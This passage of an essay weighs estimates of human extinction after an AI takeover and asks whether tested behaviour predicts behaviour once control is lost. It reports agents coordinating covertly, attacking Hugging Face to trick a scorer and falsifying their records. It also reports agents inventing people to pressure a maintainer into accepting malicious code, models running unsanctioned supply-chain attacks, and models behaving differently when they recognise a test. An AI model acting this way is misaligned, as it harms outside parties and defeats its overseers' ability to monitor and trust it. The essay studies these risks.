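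1 − (0.65 × 0.25) ≈ 0.84

which is almost exactly his original figure. But he agreed that they are correlated, because if even humans turned out not to care about rescuing other humans, he would expect less from both aliens and AIs. A positive correlation makes the chance of at least one lower than 84%, and the conditions on the 75% lower it further.

Greenblatt's relatively low estimate of extinction depends heavily on trade with beings that nobody has met. Even if such beings exist and care about humanity, they might not want what people want. Another reader suggested that some might prefer a stored copy of humanity to a living population, or might keep people in a pleasant zoo. Greenblatt thought it would be surprising if the being that offered the most wanted something that people would consider as bad as death.

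During the discussion, he raised the chance that industrial expansion kills more than half of humanity to perhaps 35%, and gave perhaps 25% for something close to extinction. If that 25% also refers only to industrial expansion, which is how the comment reads, the chance of extinction by any route rises to about 32%.

### Estimates from other people

Yudkowsky and Soares state their view of what happens if someone builds superintelligence in the title of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Takeover is a later step, so their probability of extinction after a takeover must be at least as high as their probability of extinction if superintelligence is built. Someone who is 95% sure that superintelligence, if built, will take over and everyone will die as a result must be at least 95% sure that everyone will die if it takes over, because the second probability is 0.95 divided by the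 probability of takeover, which is at most 1. Greenblatt finds this near-certainty implausible, although he first wrote his essay to explain why his own estimates of deaths and extinction were much higher than someone else's. He agrees with Yudkowsky and Soares about what an AI with no motive to spare people would do, but disagrees with them about how likely an AI is to have such a motive.

John Clark Levin replied to Greenblatt in 2026 with a much higher estimate of deaths. Most of his figures are unconditional and cover everything that might happen with superintelligence. He gives a 29% chance that everyone dies or that only a tiny fraction survive as if in a zoo, an 8% chance that between 1% and 99% of people die, and a 63% chance that fewer than 1% do. He then says that expected deaths given a takeover are about 89%. He doesn't show the calculation, but the numbers fit if takeover means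 the first two groups and the middle group loses half its people on average:

(0.29 × 1 + 0.08 × 0.5) / (0.29 + 0.08) = 0.33 / 0.37 ≈ 0.89

On this reading, extinction or something very close to it has a probability of about 78% given a takeover (0.29 / 0.37). But the calculation doesn't include any takeover in which hardly anyone dies. Suppose that 10 of the remaining 63 percentage points are cases where AIs take all power and then house and feed everybody. Levin's expected share of people killed given a takeover would fall from 89% to about 70% (0.33 / 0.47), even though he would expect the same number of deaths overall. Some of the gap between 89% and Greenblatt's 50% may therefore come from which outcomes each counts as a takeover.

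Levin also disagrees with Greenblatt, because he thinks a takeover that kills about half of humanity is very unlikely. He argues that if the oceans began to boil, people would fight back desperately, and either they would win or the AI would exterminate them to remove the threat. He adds that societies tend to hold up well until their defences fail and then collapse very quickly, as when an epidemic overwhelms the hospitals. He compares this to airliner accidents. Most kill nobody, but about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board.

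This is a good argument for expecting extremes, but it doesn't show which extreme is more likely. It also applies better during a takeover than after one. Greenblatt's AIs already have effectively all power when their industrial expansion begins, so they might be able to stop people from resisting without killing them. Levin also doubts that an AI would weigh the consequences as calmly as Greenblatt's calculation requires. He says that when current systems defy people, they are usually in a confused state or acting out a malicious character. An AI like that might kill everyone even if doing so greatly harmed its own interests, and a small motive to spare people would not prevent it.

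Paul Christiano, who had led work on language model alignment at OpenAI, gave estimates in spring 2023 that are now mainly of historical interest. Fortune (2023) reported that he told a podcast there was maybe a 10 to 20% chance of an AI takeover with many or most humans dead. That is the probability of a takeover and mass death together, so we can infer little from it about how deadly a takeover would be. At about the same time, he wrote that the chance of a takeover was 22% and the chance of most humans dying because of one was 11%, which implies a 50% chance of most humans dying if a takeover happens. By "most" he meant more than half of humanity, and he counted only deaths within ten years of powerful AI, so his chance of mass death at any time after a takeover could be higher. He also warned readers to treat his numbers as having "0.5 significant figures".

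Christiano's and Greenblatt's 50% estimates do not independently confirm each other. Christiano said that the probability of human survival depends mainly on AI systems caring a small amount about humans. His reasons for thinking they might, including acausal trade, overlap heavily with Greenblatt's. Buck Shlegeris, Greenblatt's colleague at Redwood, wrote in 2026 that he puts the probability of an AI takeover within ten years at about 35% and mostly agrees with Greenblatt about what would follow, so his view of the aftermath is hardly a separate estimate.

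Many other recent figures combine the chance of takeover with what happens afterwards. *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why*, a 2026 forum essay, multiplies the chances that each of eleven reasons for optimism is wrong to get 42.22%, then adjusts this towards the views of professional-level forecasters to reach 17.42%. One of the eleven reasons is that a misaligned superintelligence would spare us. The essay dismisses this in a sentence as never having been plausible, while Greenblatt thinks it is more likely than not. Someone who saw only the final figure would not know about this disagreement.

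### The assumption behind the spread

The probability that the AI has a motive to spare people, in Greenblatt's sense of being willing to pay a small real cost, has by far the largest effect on his result. Call it *m*. If everyone dies in industrial expansion whenever that motive is missing, and his figures for the other two routes stay the same, then

P(extinction | takeover) = 1 − (*m* × 0.96 × 0.95) = 1 − 0.912*m*

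With Greenblatt's 85% for *m*, this gives a 22.5% chance of extinction. If only the AI's own caring counts, and not trade, *m* is between 35% and 50%, and extinction is between 54% and 68% likely. A reader of Redwood Research's essay who shared many of Greenblatt's intuitions put *m* at no more than 10 to 15%, which makes extinction 86 to 91% likely. If *m* is zero, extinction is certain. Changing *m* alone therefore accounts for almost the whole difference between Greenblatt's position and that of Yudkowsky and Soares.

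His other inputs matter much less unless they change drastically. If you keep *m* at 85% and double the chances of extinction from the takeover itself and from AIs that want people dead, the total rises only to about 30%. Levin's position requires a drastic change, since he thinks resistance would often end in extermination. For the total to reach 78% with *m* at 85%, the chance that the takeover itself causes extinction would have to rise from 5% to about 73%.

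Some observations could narrow the range of estimates for the takeover itself. An AI that depends on people to run its power stations and chip factories needs to keep them alive, so how quickly robots replace human labour affects how soon mass killing would become useful to it. History is less helpful. Greenblatt points out that human coups usually kill a small share of the population, but coup leaders normally want a country to rule and need its inhabitants to work and fight for them, which an AI with enough robots would not. *AI Reference Classes* (Freitas Groff, 2023) uses a harsher comparison, the share of large animals that became extinct shortly after humans arrived. That may be a fair guide to what happens when the newcomer has little motive to spare anyone. It doesn't tell us how likely an AI is to have such a motive, because people train AIs and may influence their motives, whereas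 those animals had no such influence over humans.

No observation in the next few years would settle whether distant aliens would trade resources for human survival, but an AI's own caring is easier to study. Researchers could give a model a task and a budget, and let it spend some of the budget protecting people whose welfare has nothing to do with the task. They could then raise the budget from a hundred units to a million and make the other uses of the money more attractive. Greenblatt would expect the model to keep protecting people, while a model like the fruit buyer would stop as soon as it found something better to buy.

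The incidents of 2026, in which AI systems broke into other organisations' databases and did other things that they admitted were wrong, are limited evidence of how an AI would treat people after a takeover. *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why* gives them as a reason to be less confident that intelligence brings moral goodness, but calls them fairly weak evidence. They suggest that these systems' concern for people was not strong enough to keep them from harmful shortcuts. But Greenblatt's argument needs only an AI that cares enough to devote a billionth of its resources to people, and a system could easily care that much and still steal data.

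Budget experiments would be better evidence, but an AI that had taken over might have changed its goals since anyone last tested it, or built successors with different goals. The experiments would also be evidence about *m* only if a model treats people the same way when it believes nobody can stop it.

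## Whether behaviour under oversight shows what an AI does without it

Everything anyone has seen an AI do happened while people could still switch it off. More observations of this kind won't help much in predicting what an AI would do beyond human control if it can tell the two situations apart and has a reason to act differently. Similarly, even perfect measurements of a million cars beside a visible speed camera could mislead you about how fast people drive on an empty road at night without one, because drivers know where the cameras are.

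Step 3 of the sceptic's argument is that an AI's behaviour under oversight doesn't show what it would do without it. This is true if "show" means "prove". But the conclusion that we have no idea what the AI would do depends on a stronger claim, that behaviour under oversight is no evidence at all, which is much harder to defend. For example, someone who speeds past a camera probably also speeds where there is no camera.

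### The gap between before and after

Yudkowsky and Soares give the best-known version of the argument in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that before an AI is powerful enough to kill everyone, its makers can get things wrong, learn and try again. Afterwards their methods have to work, in conditions where nobody has tested them. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to a space probe, which engineers can test on the ground but can't repair after launch.

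An AI might behave differently after the threshold because it had been pretending. If it wants something that people would refuse to give it, it has a reason to behave well until their refusal no longer matters. But it might also behave differently without ever having pretended. Someone who has never had more than £1,000 may sincerely believe that he would give away most of a fortune, then win one and find out that he was wrong. Similarly, an AI could be honest in every test, and a perfect lie detector could confirm this, but nobody, including the AI, would know what it would do with powers it had never had.

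Yudkowsky and Soares are close to certain that everyone would die after humans lost control, and they use the gap between acting under oversight and acting without it to argue that good behaviour now should not reassure us. The sceptic starts from the same gap and concludes that there is no probability to give. The gap weakens the evidence from behaviour under oversight, but by itself it supports neither near-certainty of death nor the view that no probability can be given. What we can predict also depends on other evidence, such as the arguments about motives and resources.

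The usual reply is that an AI's behaviour and its chance of escape both change gradually, so people can sample the behaviour along the way. Systems get small opportunities first, such as an hour when nobody is watching, and the less capable ones will often misjudge their chances and act too early. Each attempt provides evidence from somewhat closer to the point where humans lose control. This reply works only if people notice the early attempts and if each new system is similar enough to the previous ones for a trend to be informative. Even then, predicting what an AI would do once nobody could stop it requires extrapolation, because no sample can include such an AI.

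### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent has to break into software. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from one another. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of those joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR judged that they mainly wanted to understand how the automated scorer worked so that they could trick it. Many had tasks that a mistake in the benchmark had made impossible, so they could pass only by cheating.

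Of the 1,200 agents that used the message board, 700 (58%) joined the attack. That percentage isn't the probability that an agent will attack a company when it gets the chance, because the message-board users were only some of the agents OpenAI launched. Even if it launched only 20,000, the 700 were 3.5% of them. The agents also didn't decide independently. One of them coordinated hundreds of others, and they divided the work, so the 700 decisions are in some ways closer to a single decision.

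There were warning signs. Redwood Research, which took part in the investigation, reports that, by OpenAI's account, agents had been using unsanctioned message boards in training since May. But even people who knew that an attack had happened misjudged it. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, lists five things she got wrong at the start. She had expected a few separate escapes, and she had assumed that the agents wanted to steal the answers to their tasks. They already had a way to produce the answers, but wrongly believed that the scorer would also check how they had got them. She was also surprised by how much the agents communicated, that they tried to falsify their own records, and that some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group.

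This case illustrates Vingean uncertainty and its limits. A forecaster could have predicted that agents trained to pass tests would try hard to pass, even if they had to cheat. Almost nobody would have predicted that this would lead them to attack another company, and the attack was what mattered to Hugging Face.

The agents never crossed the threshold. Hugging Face noticed the breach and disclosed it, and OpenAI later confirmed that its agents were responsible. But people may not have stopped the attack. Activity declined after many of the agents' runs ended early on 12 July, and METR could not establish why they ended.

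### AISI's 122 runs

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had its own incident later that month. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge by seven models, with open internet access and with the developers' filters against cyberattacks switched off. In 10 runs, agents took unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure the volunteer who maintained it, but he refused the code.

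Ten out of 122 is about 8%. For a 95% confidence interval, take *p* = 10/122, *n* = 122 and *z* = 1.96 in Wilson's formula:

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

This gives an interval of about 4.5% to 14%. The formula is valid only if the runs are independent and equally likely to go wrong, and both conditions are doubtful here. AISI found that agents left behind accounts and files that later agents discovered and used, so one bad run made others more likely. Most of the 19 unsanctioned actions belonged to a single line of activity. If the 122 runs were only as informative as 30 independent ones, the interval would widen to about 3% to 23%.

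The models also differed a great deal:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share | 95% interval, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 21% | 11–35% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 3% | 0.5–15% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0–8% |
| All | 122 | 10 | 8% | 4.5–14% |

The 8% average therefore describes none of the models well, and it would have been higher if AISI had run Mythos 5 more often.

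AISI writes that it did not anticipate behaviour of this extent and severity, but results it had published a few days earlier came close to forecasting the frequency. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reported that every model in AISI's cyber evaluations sometimes tried to cheat, meaning it took an out-of-scope or prohibited action. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives rates from 7.8% for Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. At those rates, about 10 to 17 of the 122 runs would have been bad, and 10 were.

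The close match is partly luck, since the tasks and the mix of models were different. The earlier rates also covered things as mild as looking up a solution online, and no one could have predicted from them that an agent would invent people to deceive a stranger. Anyone who used them to judge by model family would have been misled too, because Mythos Preview cheated least of all, but Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of the 19 actions in July.

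AISI stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert, but the behaviour had begun three days before. AISI says that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

### A test built from past incidents

After July, AISI knew what to look for. In *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026) put models into simulations of difficult cybersecurity tasks. In these simulations, earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to be on by accident. Nobody asked the models for a supply-chain attack, which tampers with software the target uses instead of attacking the target directly, and every target outside the task was off limits. GPT-6 Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's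 GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026).

People came closer to forecasting this case than the other two. AISI expected newer models to repeat a kind of behaviour it had already seen, built a test for it, and found it. But AISI says that spotting failures no earlier model has shown is still an open problem, and those failures may matter most after the threshold.

The rates depended heavily on small details. Souly and colleagues took the ten scenarios in which Astra had misbehaved most and added one line saying that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope. Attacks fell from 26 out of 50 runs to 4 out of 49. Before that change, Astra asked for permission to do something specific in 82% of runs of these scenarios. The same automatic reply always told it to proceed using its best judgement. In 44% of runs Astra treated this as permission, sometimes after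 working out that no person had written it. Because no person answered Astra's requests, these runs are about as close as a safe experiment can get to an AI whose overseers have gone.

OpenAI's own tests ranked the models in the opposite order. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* quotes OpenAI figures showing that Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time and Astra never did. Both results may be right, because the tests used different scenarios and AISI had switched off safeguards that would probably have blocked much of the behaviour it saw. But anyone tracking a trend towards the threshold would see a rise in one set of results and a fall in the other.

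### How large the steps are

The events of 2026 partly support the reply that behaviour changes by degrees. The Hugging Face attack had precursors, and The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents defied their users, broke out of tests or faked results. People can therefore collect samples of such behaviour before they lose control of an AI.

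The steps between the samples were large, however. Cotra compares the attack with typical cheating six months earlier, when a single agent might edit a test so that its own code would pass. She feels that the attack is more than halfway from that kind of cheating to a full takeover, and that another jump of the same size might lead agents to try to keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company. Her "more than half" is an impression, since nobody has a way to measure this distance. If she is roughly right, there may be only one or two more observations before a takeover.

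Abilities can also jump. AISI spent five months building a simulated company network and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, but GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every run that it finished, and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve of its attempts. AISI's prediction was therefore wrong within the year, even though AISI knew more about the test than anyone else. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) explains that a mistake in the network's set-up gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended, so the result slightly overstates their ability. The test also counted only complete success, so Sol might have been closer to breaking in than its score of zero suggests.

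More capable models don't necessarily behave worse. AISI found no clear link between how capable a model was and how often it cheated, and attributed much of the difference between models to how developers had trained them. Developers can therefore do something about cheating, but their next change to training methods could also break any trend forecasters have found.

### When a model recognises a test

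Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that someone is testing it, which may change how it behaves. Suppose, as a simple case, that a model would do harm in a fraction *r* of the situations it takes to be real, and never when it recognises a test. If it recognises a fraction *a* of its tests, researchers will see harm in a fraction *r* × (1 − *a*) of all its tests.

Suppose a dangerous model recognises 95% of tests and behaves harmlessly in them, but causes harm in 20% of the rest (*a* = 0.95, *r* = 0.2). Harm then appears in 1% of tests, so the probability of 50 clean tests in a row is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 0.61. If you initially thought the model was equally likely to be dangerous in this way or completely harmless, 50 clean tests should lower your credence that it is dangerous only from 0.5 to 0.61/1.61, or about 0.38. If a dangerous model never recognised tests, the probability of a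 clean record would be 0.8⁵⁰, about 1 in 70,000, and you could practically rule the danger out. If it always recognised them, your credence would stay at 0.5 however many tests the model passed.

Recent models recognise tests often enough to make some results hard to trust. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, AISI's follow-up to its July incident, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the moment before the worst attack and let several models carry on from there. They left GPT-6 Astra's results out of this part of the study because the model was too aware of the simulation for them to trust the conclusions. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 did much better than the company's earlier models, but the investigators think this may be partly because it reasoned more about whether someone was testing its alignment. Most of the 13 somewhat older models that Huang and colleagues tested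 could notice oversight, but few did much to undermine it. The models averaged 0.71 for situational awareness, which includes noticing that someone is monitoring them, but only 0.21 for sabotaging the controls on them and 0.18 for hiding their abilities. These scores come from batteries of tests, so 0.71 doesn't mean that a model recognises 71% of tests.

Test results that show no misbehaviour are therefore hard to interpret. One set of AISI tests placed models partway through an attempt to sabotage safety research. Mythos Preview actively continued the sabotage 7% of the time, and Opus 4.7 never did. This could mean that Opus 4.7 is safer, or that it was better at recognising that it was being tested. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly acknowledges that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

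In AISI's incident, Mythos 5 described the real people it was targeting as simulated, and went on attacking them. People usually worry about a different case, in which a model behaves better because it thinks it is being tested. Järviniemi and colleagues then tested how much evidence would change Mythos 5's behaviour. They edited the model's summary of its earlier work, adding up to 16 pieces of information that suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. The more they added, the more often Mythos 5 correctly said, when asked directly, that the attack would harm someone real and was out of scope. But when it resumed the task, it attacked in every sample, even with all 16 additions. After they added a section that explicitly told it not to attack, it still did so in 3 of 25 samples.

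Six of the seven models in this comparison often attacked in situations where, if asked, they said that attacking would hurt real people. So asking a model what it would do is a poor way to predict what it will do during a long, difficult task. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that alignment training may carry over better to answering questions than to doing hard work. If so, a forecast for an AI beyond the threshold should rely much more on what it did in long tasks than on what it said about itself.

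Bad behaviour under oversight is generally better evidence than good behaviour. A model that recognises a test has an obvious reason to behave well and usually less reason to behave badly, although some models may attack because they think the situation is a game. Järviniemi and colleagues still advise evaluators to treat such attacks as important evidence of misalignment, because models sometimes believe they are in a simulation when they are not. An AI that had really escaped might also wrongly believe it was in a simulation for a while and keep behaving as it had in tests, though that belief should become harder to keep with each month that nobody switched it off.

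Evaluators also have to trust their records. METR found that in about 7% of the Hugging Face transcripts it evaluated, an agent had made it look as if it had run one command when it had run another. These were small experiments aimed at the automated scorer. More thorough tampering would be harder to detect, and evaluators would then be unsure even of how an AI had behaved under oversight.

### Forecasting rare behaviour from small samples

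Some researchers have studied prediction itself by forecasting what a model will do and then checking. The simplest method is to run the model many times and count how often a behaviour occurs, but this can miss rare behaviour. Wu and Hilton, in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024), point out that if a behaviour has a probability much smaller than 1/*n*, then *n* samples will almost always contain no examples of it. A thousand runs without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of one in ten thousand or one in ten billion. With no failures in *n* independent runs, you can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 3/*n*. For a thousand runs that limit is 0.3%, which is a weak guarantee for a model that people will use a billion times.

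*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), by Erik Jones and colleagues, uses more information from each prompt. They estimate the probability that the model will misbehave, which can be tiny, instead of just recording whether it did. They then look at how the highest of these probabilities grows as they try more prompts. Suppose the worst prompt in 100 has a one-in-a-million chance of producing the behaviour, the worst in 1,000 has one in 100,000, and the worst in 10,000 has one in 10,000. If the pattern holds, the worst in a million will have a chance of one in 100, although nobody has yet seen the behaviour. The real method fits a curve from the statistics of extreme values, but the idea is the same. Jones and colleagues found that such forecasts could work for up to about a thousand times as many prompts as they had tested, for behaviours that included helping with dangerous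 chemistry and choosing actions that seek power.

This is direct evidence against the claim that people can't predict behaviour they have never observed. But the method extrapolates from a small number of ordinary situations to a large number of them, so it depends on the new prompts being of the same kind as the old ones. Situations after the threshold would be of a different kind, and fitting a curve to ordinary prompts doesn't show where on the curve they would fall.

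Researchers also want examples of rare failures, so they know what they are forecasting. *PosteriorBench* (2026) compares methods for producing realistic examples without waiting for them to occur by chance. None of the earlier training methods it covers beat a simple baseline, which collects genuine examples by repeated sampling and then trains the model to produce more like them. That baseline works only if the behaviour appears often enough in the samples.

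### Whether researchers foresaw emergent misalignment

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues reported training OpenAI's GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples of code with hidden security flaws. The training data contained nothing about ethics or people. In about 20% of its answers to a selection of unrelated questions, the retrained model made statements such as that AIs should enslave humans, while the original model never did. They called this emergent misalignment.

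Before publishing, the team showed other researchers a long list of possible experimental results, with the real ones mixed in, and asked how surprising each would be. The researchers rated the real results as highly surprising. Asking them beforehand was a good precaution against hindsight, because people who have already heard a result tend to think they would have expected it. The survey didn't quite test forecasting, since nobody had to predict a result or put a probability on it.

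The failure to foresee emergent misalignment supports the sceptic. A small and apparently narrow change altered a model's behaviour in situations far from its training, which is what Yudkowsky and Soares fear crossing the threshold will do. However, other researchers then reproduced the effect across many models, and Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that a model's internal activity before the narrow training could predict how well it would score on particular questions afterwards. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes the cause as still contested, and notes that the measured size of the effect shifts when a different judge scores the same answers. Researchers were able to go from surprise to partial prediction within about a year and a half because they could repeat the experiment as often as they liked, which nobody will be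 able to do with a loss of control.

### A score for loss of control

The most direct attempt at prediction is the behavioural framework that Huang and colleagues published in November 2026. They reason, partly from criminology, that an AI escapes control only if it has a motive that conflicts with what people want, the ability to do harm and the ability to evade monitoring. They divide these factors into 13 aspects, such as self-preservation, skill at cyberattacks and deception, and measure them with 29 tasks. Then they multiply the three factor scores. A model that scored 0.4 for motive, 0.7 for ability and 0.4 for evasion would get a total of about 0.11. If only its evasion score fell, to 0.1, the total would fall to about 0.03. The actual totals ranged from 0.06 to 0.17.

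To test whether the score predicts failures, they ran 13 models through 400 longer test cases in sealed simulations. A case counted as a failure only if the model completed the harmful objective and the monitor, an older AI model, missed it. The correlation between a model's score and its average failure rate was 0.84, which means the score accounts for about 71% of the variation between models. When they compared models on individual scenarios, the correlation was 0.57, which accounts for about 32%. The score therefore predicts which models are riskier overall much better than it predicts where a particular model will fail.

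Thirteen models is a small sample. The standard calculation puts the 95% interval for the 0.84 at roughly 0.54 to 0.95, and five of the 13 come from the same family, so the true uncertainty is larger. Some scenarios also push models towards the harm. In one, the instructions tell the model to keep a secret copy of malicious code it is supposed to destroy. A failure there shows that the model will go along with a bad instruction and hide it, which is worrying, but it is weaker evidence that the model would do such a thing unprompted, as the agents did in July.

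A harder test would be to score a new model before its release, publish a predicted rate of unsanctioned actions, and compare it with what the model does over the following year. Huang and colleagues measured scores and failure rates on existing models, and every failure took place in a simulation that the model might have recognised as one. In their results, Gemini 3 Pro was more prone to failure than GPT-5.2, although the two were about equally capable. Whatever causes that difference might well persist if nobody could stop either model, so the score gives some reason to expect Gemini 3 Pro to be the more dangerous of the two, but it is much less useful for predicting whether either would leave people alive.

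## What follows from having no idea

Step 4 of the sceptical argument is that we have no idea what would happen, because nobody can predict a smarter agent's moves, know its goals or rely on its behaviour under oversight. The evidence so far does give us some idea, though a poor one. But suppose the sceptic is right. People who start from roughly that position recommend opposite things. The philosopher Richard Chappell argues in *The Basic Argument for AI Safety* (2026) that uncertainty with such high stakes calls for caution and research. The economist Tyler Cowen argued in March 2023 that we should go ahead with AI.

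### Cowen's case for going ahead

Cowen's argument appeared on his blog, Marginal Revolution, in *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (2023). It concerns advanced AI in general, not only AI that people can no longer control. He says nobody had any real idea what printing would lead to when it began in Europe, and that the same was true of fossil fuels. Printing made the scientific and industrial revolutions possible, but also spread the writings of Lenin, Hitler and Mao. Cowen thinks anyone replaying history would still choose to have printing. He accepts that people can predict the short-term effects of such technologies imperfectly, but says nobody is good at predicting even the medium-term effects.

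He concludes that the right attitude to AI is "radical agnosticism", under which every specific scenario is unlikely. On this view, human extinction is a distant possibility, but so is every other future anyone can describe.

Cowen also explains why careful people might come to expect a catastrophe anyway. Destroying things is easier than creating them, so destruction is easier to describe. A clever monk in 1450 could have described in one sentence how cheap books might spread heresy and start a war, but he could hardly have described modern medicine, which depended on thousands of discoveries by people not yet born. After another year of thought, he would probably have had a longer list of disasters and not many more benefits. He might have felt that he was learning about the future, when he was mostly learning what he could imagine. Cowen calls this an illusion of predictability and says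 that our "inner Hayekian" should pull us away from it. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued that knowledge is scattered among millions of people, so no single observer can see in advance how a society will adjust.

Long arguments can make the illusion worse. Cowen makes fun of a nine-part argument for AI risk built on eight new concepts. If you were 90% sure of each of nine steps, given the ones before it, the probability that all nine were true would be 0.9⁹, or about 39%, but you might well feel much surer after agreeing nine times. The conclusion could also be true for some other reason, so 39% is only a minimum for its probability.

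Some recent evidence suggests that vivid stories and passing moods affect these judgements. The Irish Times' *Wall Street’s latest AI jitters reveal a nervous market* (2026) describes how a blog post by Citrini Research briefly shook Wall Street by imagining mass unemployment and a financial crisis in 2028. Citrini had called the post a thought experiment. When readers asked the economics blogger Noah Smith why he had become more pessimistic about AI, he wrote in *Updated thoughts on AI risk* that the simple answer was a bad mood, because his rabbit was ill, but he also thought that things had become scarier since 2023.

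Cowen gives people a good reason to distrust their own pessimism about new technology, but that reason is much weaker once humans have lost control. Hayek's point is reassuring because millions of people notice problems and respond to them in ways that no forecaster could list. After printing arrived, people could still change their laws, schools and churches. After humans lose control, the AI could block or ignore their responses, so Hayek's point no longer gives us much reason to expect people to adapt in ways we can't imagine.

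Cowen anticipates the objection that nobody would board a plane with radical uncertainty about whether it could land. He answers that staying on the ground isn't an option. Americans have lived through an unusual period of safety and slow technological change, and he thinks this will end soon whatever they do about AI, so they might as well get something in return. He expects immense benefits from AI, including help with other existential risks, and would prefer America to lead its development. He also sees no prospect of an international agreement to slow down. For these reasons, he concludes that "we should take the plunge" and go ahead with AI.

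### Alexander's reply

The blogger Scott Alexander replied in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. The fallacy is to conclude that a situation will be fine because it is completely uncertain. He asks readers to imagine that astronomers have spotted a hundred-mile-long alien starship heading for Earth. Nobody would have any idea what was about to happen, and it would be strange to find that reassuring.

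Alexander then looks for a premise that would make the argument work. Perhaps Cowen means that few things have ever threatened to kill everyone, so we should assume AI won't either unless we have strong evidence. There have been about a hundred major inventions since agriculture, and none of them wiped out humanity, which suggests a rate of about 0%. But Alexander points out that we could just as well count the dozen or so times that a more intelligent species succeeded an earlier one, as *Homo erectus* succeeded *Homo habilis*. On his rough telling, the successor wiped out its predecessor every time, which suggests a rate of about 100%. He offers that figure only to show that choosing between these reference classes takes an argument, which Cowen doesn't give.

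Correcting for the small number of cases still leaves the two estimates far apart. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard correction, estimates the chance of an event that has happened *k* times in *n* trials as (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 2). This gives 1/102, or about 1%, for the inventions and 13/14, or about 93%, for the species. The record of inventions is also biased. If one of them had killed everyone, nobody would be left to count it, so anyone able to count will find a rate of zero.

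Neither class is a close match for an AI beyond the threshold. None of the inventions could resist when people tried to stop using them, and *Homo habilis* didn't train *Homo erectus* the way people train an AI. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think the lack of a suitable reference class is a reason to reject such forecasts altogether.

Alexander next suggests that Cowen is counting scenarios. The aliens might want to study us, convert us to their religion or buy some uranium and leave. If you list a hundred such possibilities and the aliens kill everyone in only one, the chance of death seems to be 1%. If you list more than two hundred, it falls below 0.5%. This can't be right, because making up more stories doesn't make the aliens any safer. The stories also differ in how likely and how detailed they are.

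Cowen is right that every specific future is unlikely, but it is easy to make the same mistake with this claim. Suppose there are 1,000 detailed scenarios for what follows loss of control, each with a probability of 0.1%. If everyone dies in 300 of them, the probability of extinction is 30%. If everyone dies in 900, it is 90%. Many different scenarios would end in extinction, so you can't infer its total probability from the fact that each one is unlikely.

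Alexander also considers the rule that a danger has zero probability until someone proves it. He compares this to what doctors did early in the coronavirus pandemic. They found no studies of whether the virus spread between people and told the public there was no evidence that it did, although there was also no evidence that it didn't.

These are good replies to the idea that uncertainty makes AI safe, but Cowen never quite says that. He expects severe disruption, supports alignment research and has funded some. He favors going ahead because he thinks the old stability is ending anyway, and Alexander doesn't discuss this reason.

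Cowen's comparison of going ahead with holding back has a different weakness, because it depends on predicting that AI's benefits will be immense, that AI will help with other existential risks and that countries won't cooperate. At least the first two are predictions about the medium-term effects of a radical technology, which he says nobody is good at making. If radical agnosticism makes extinction a distant possibility, it should make the benefits one too.

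There are also options between going ahead and standing still. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, calls for improving AI's capabilities more slowly so that work on preventing the risks can keep up, and he expects that progress will still seem fast. Six months earlier, in *How to Lose the AI Arms Race* (2026), Cowen opposed having the government slow AI down because America's enemies wouldn't slow down too. He may be right, but his argument depends on a prediction about governments and companies, which someone who claimed to have no idea about the future couldn't make.

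### Why total uncertainty does not mean 50%

Alexander makes a mistake of his own near the end of his reply. He says that if you are totally uncertain about a statement, such as "bloxors are greeblic", you should give it a probability of 50%. He doesn't use this rule for AI. His own figure for extinction at the time was 33%, which he said he had reached after a lot of thought. But the rule appears to let the sceptic choose a number with no evidence at all.

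It is a case of the principle of indifference. If you have *n* possibilities and no reason to think any of them more likely than another, you give each a probability of 1/*n*. This works well for a die, because its six faces are physically alike and everyone agrees that there are six. It works badly for the aftermath of losing control, because the answer depends on how you divide up the possibilities. Suppose there are eight billion people and you claim to know nothing about how many would survive:

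| How you divide the possibilities | Probability of extinction |
|---|---|
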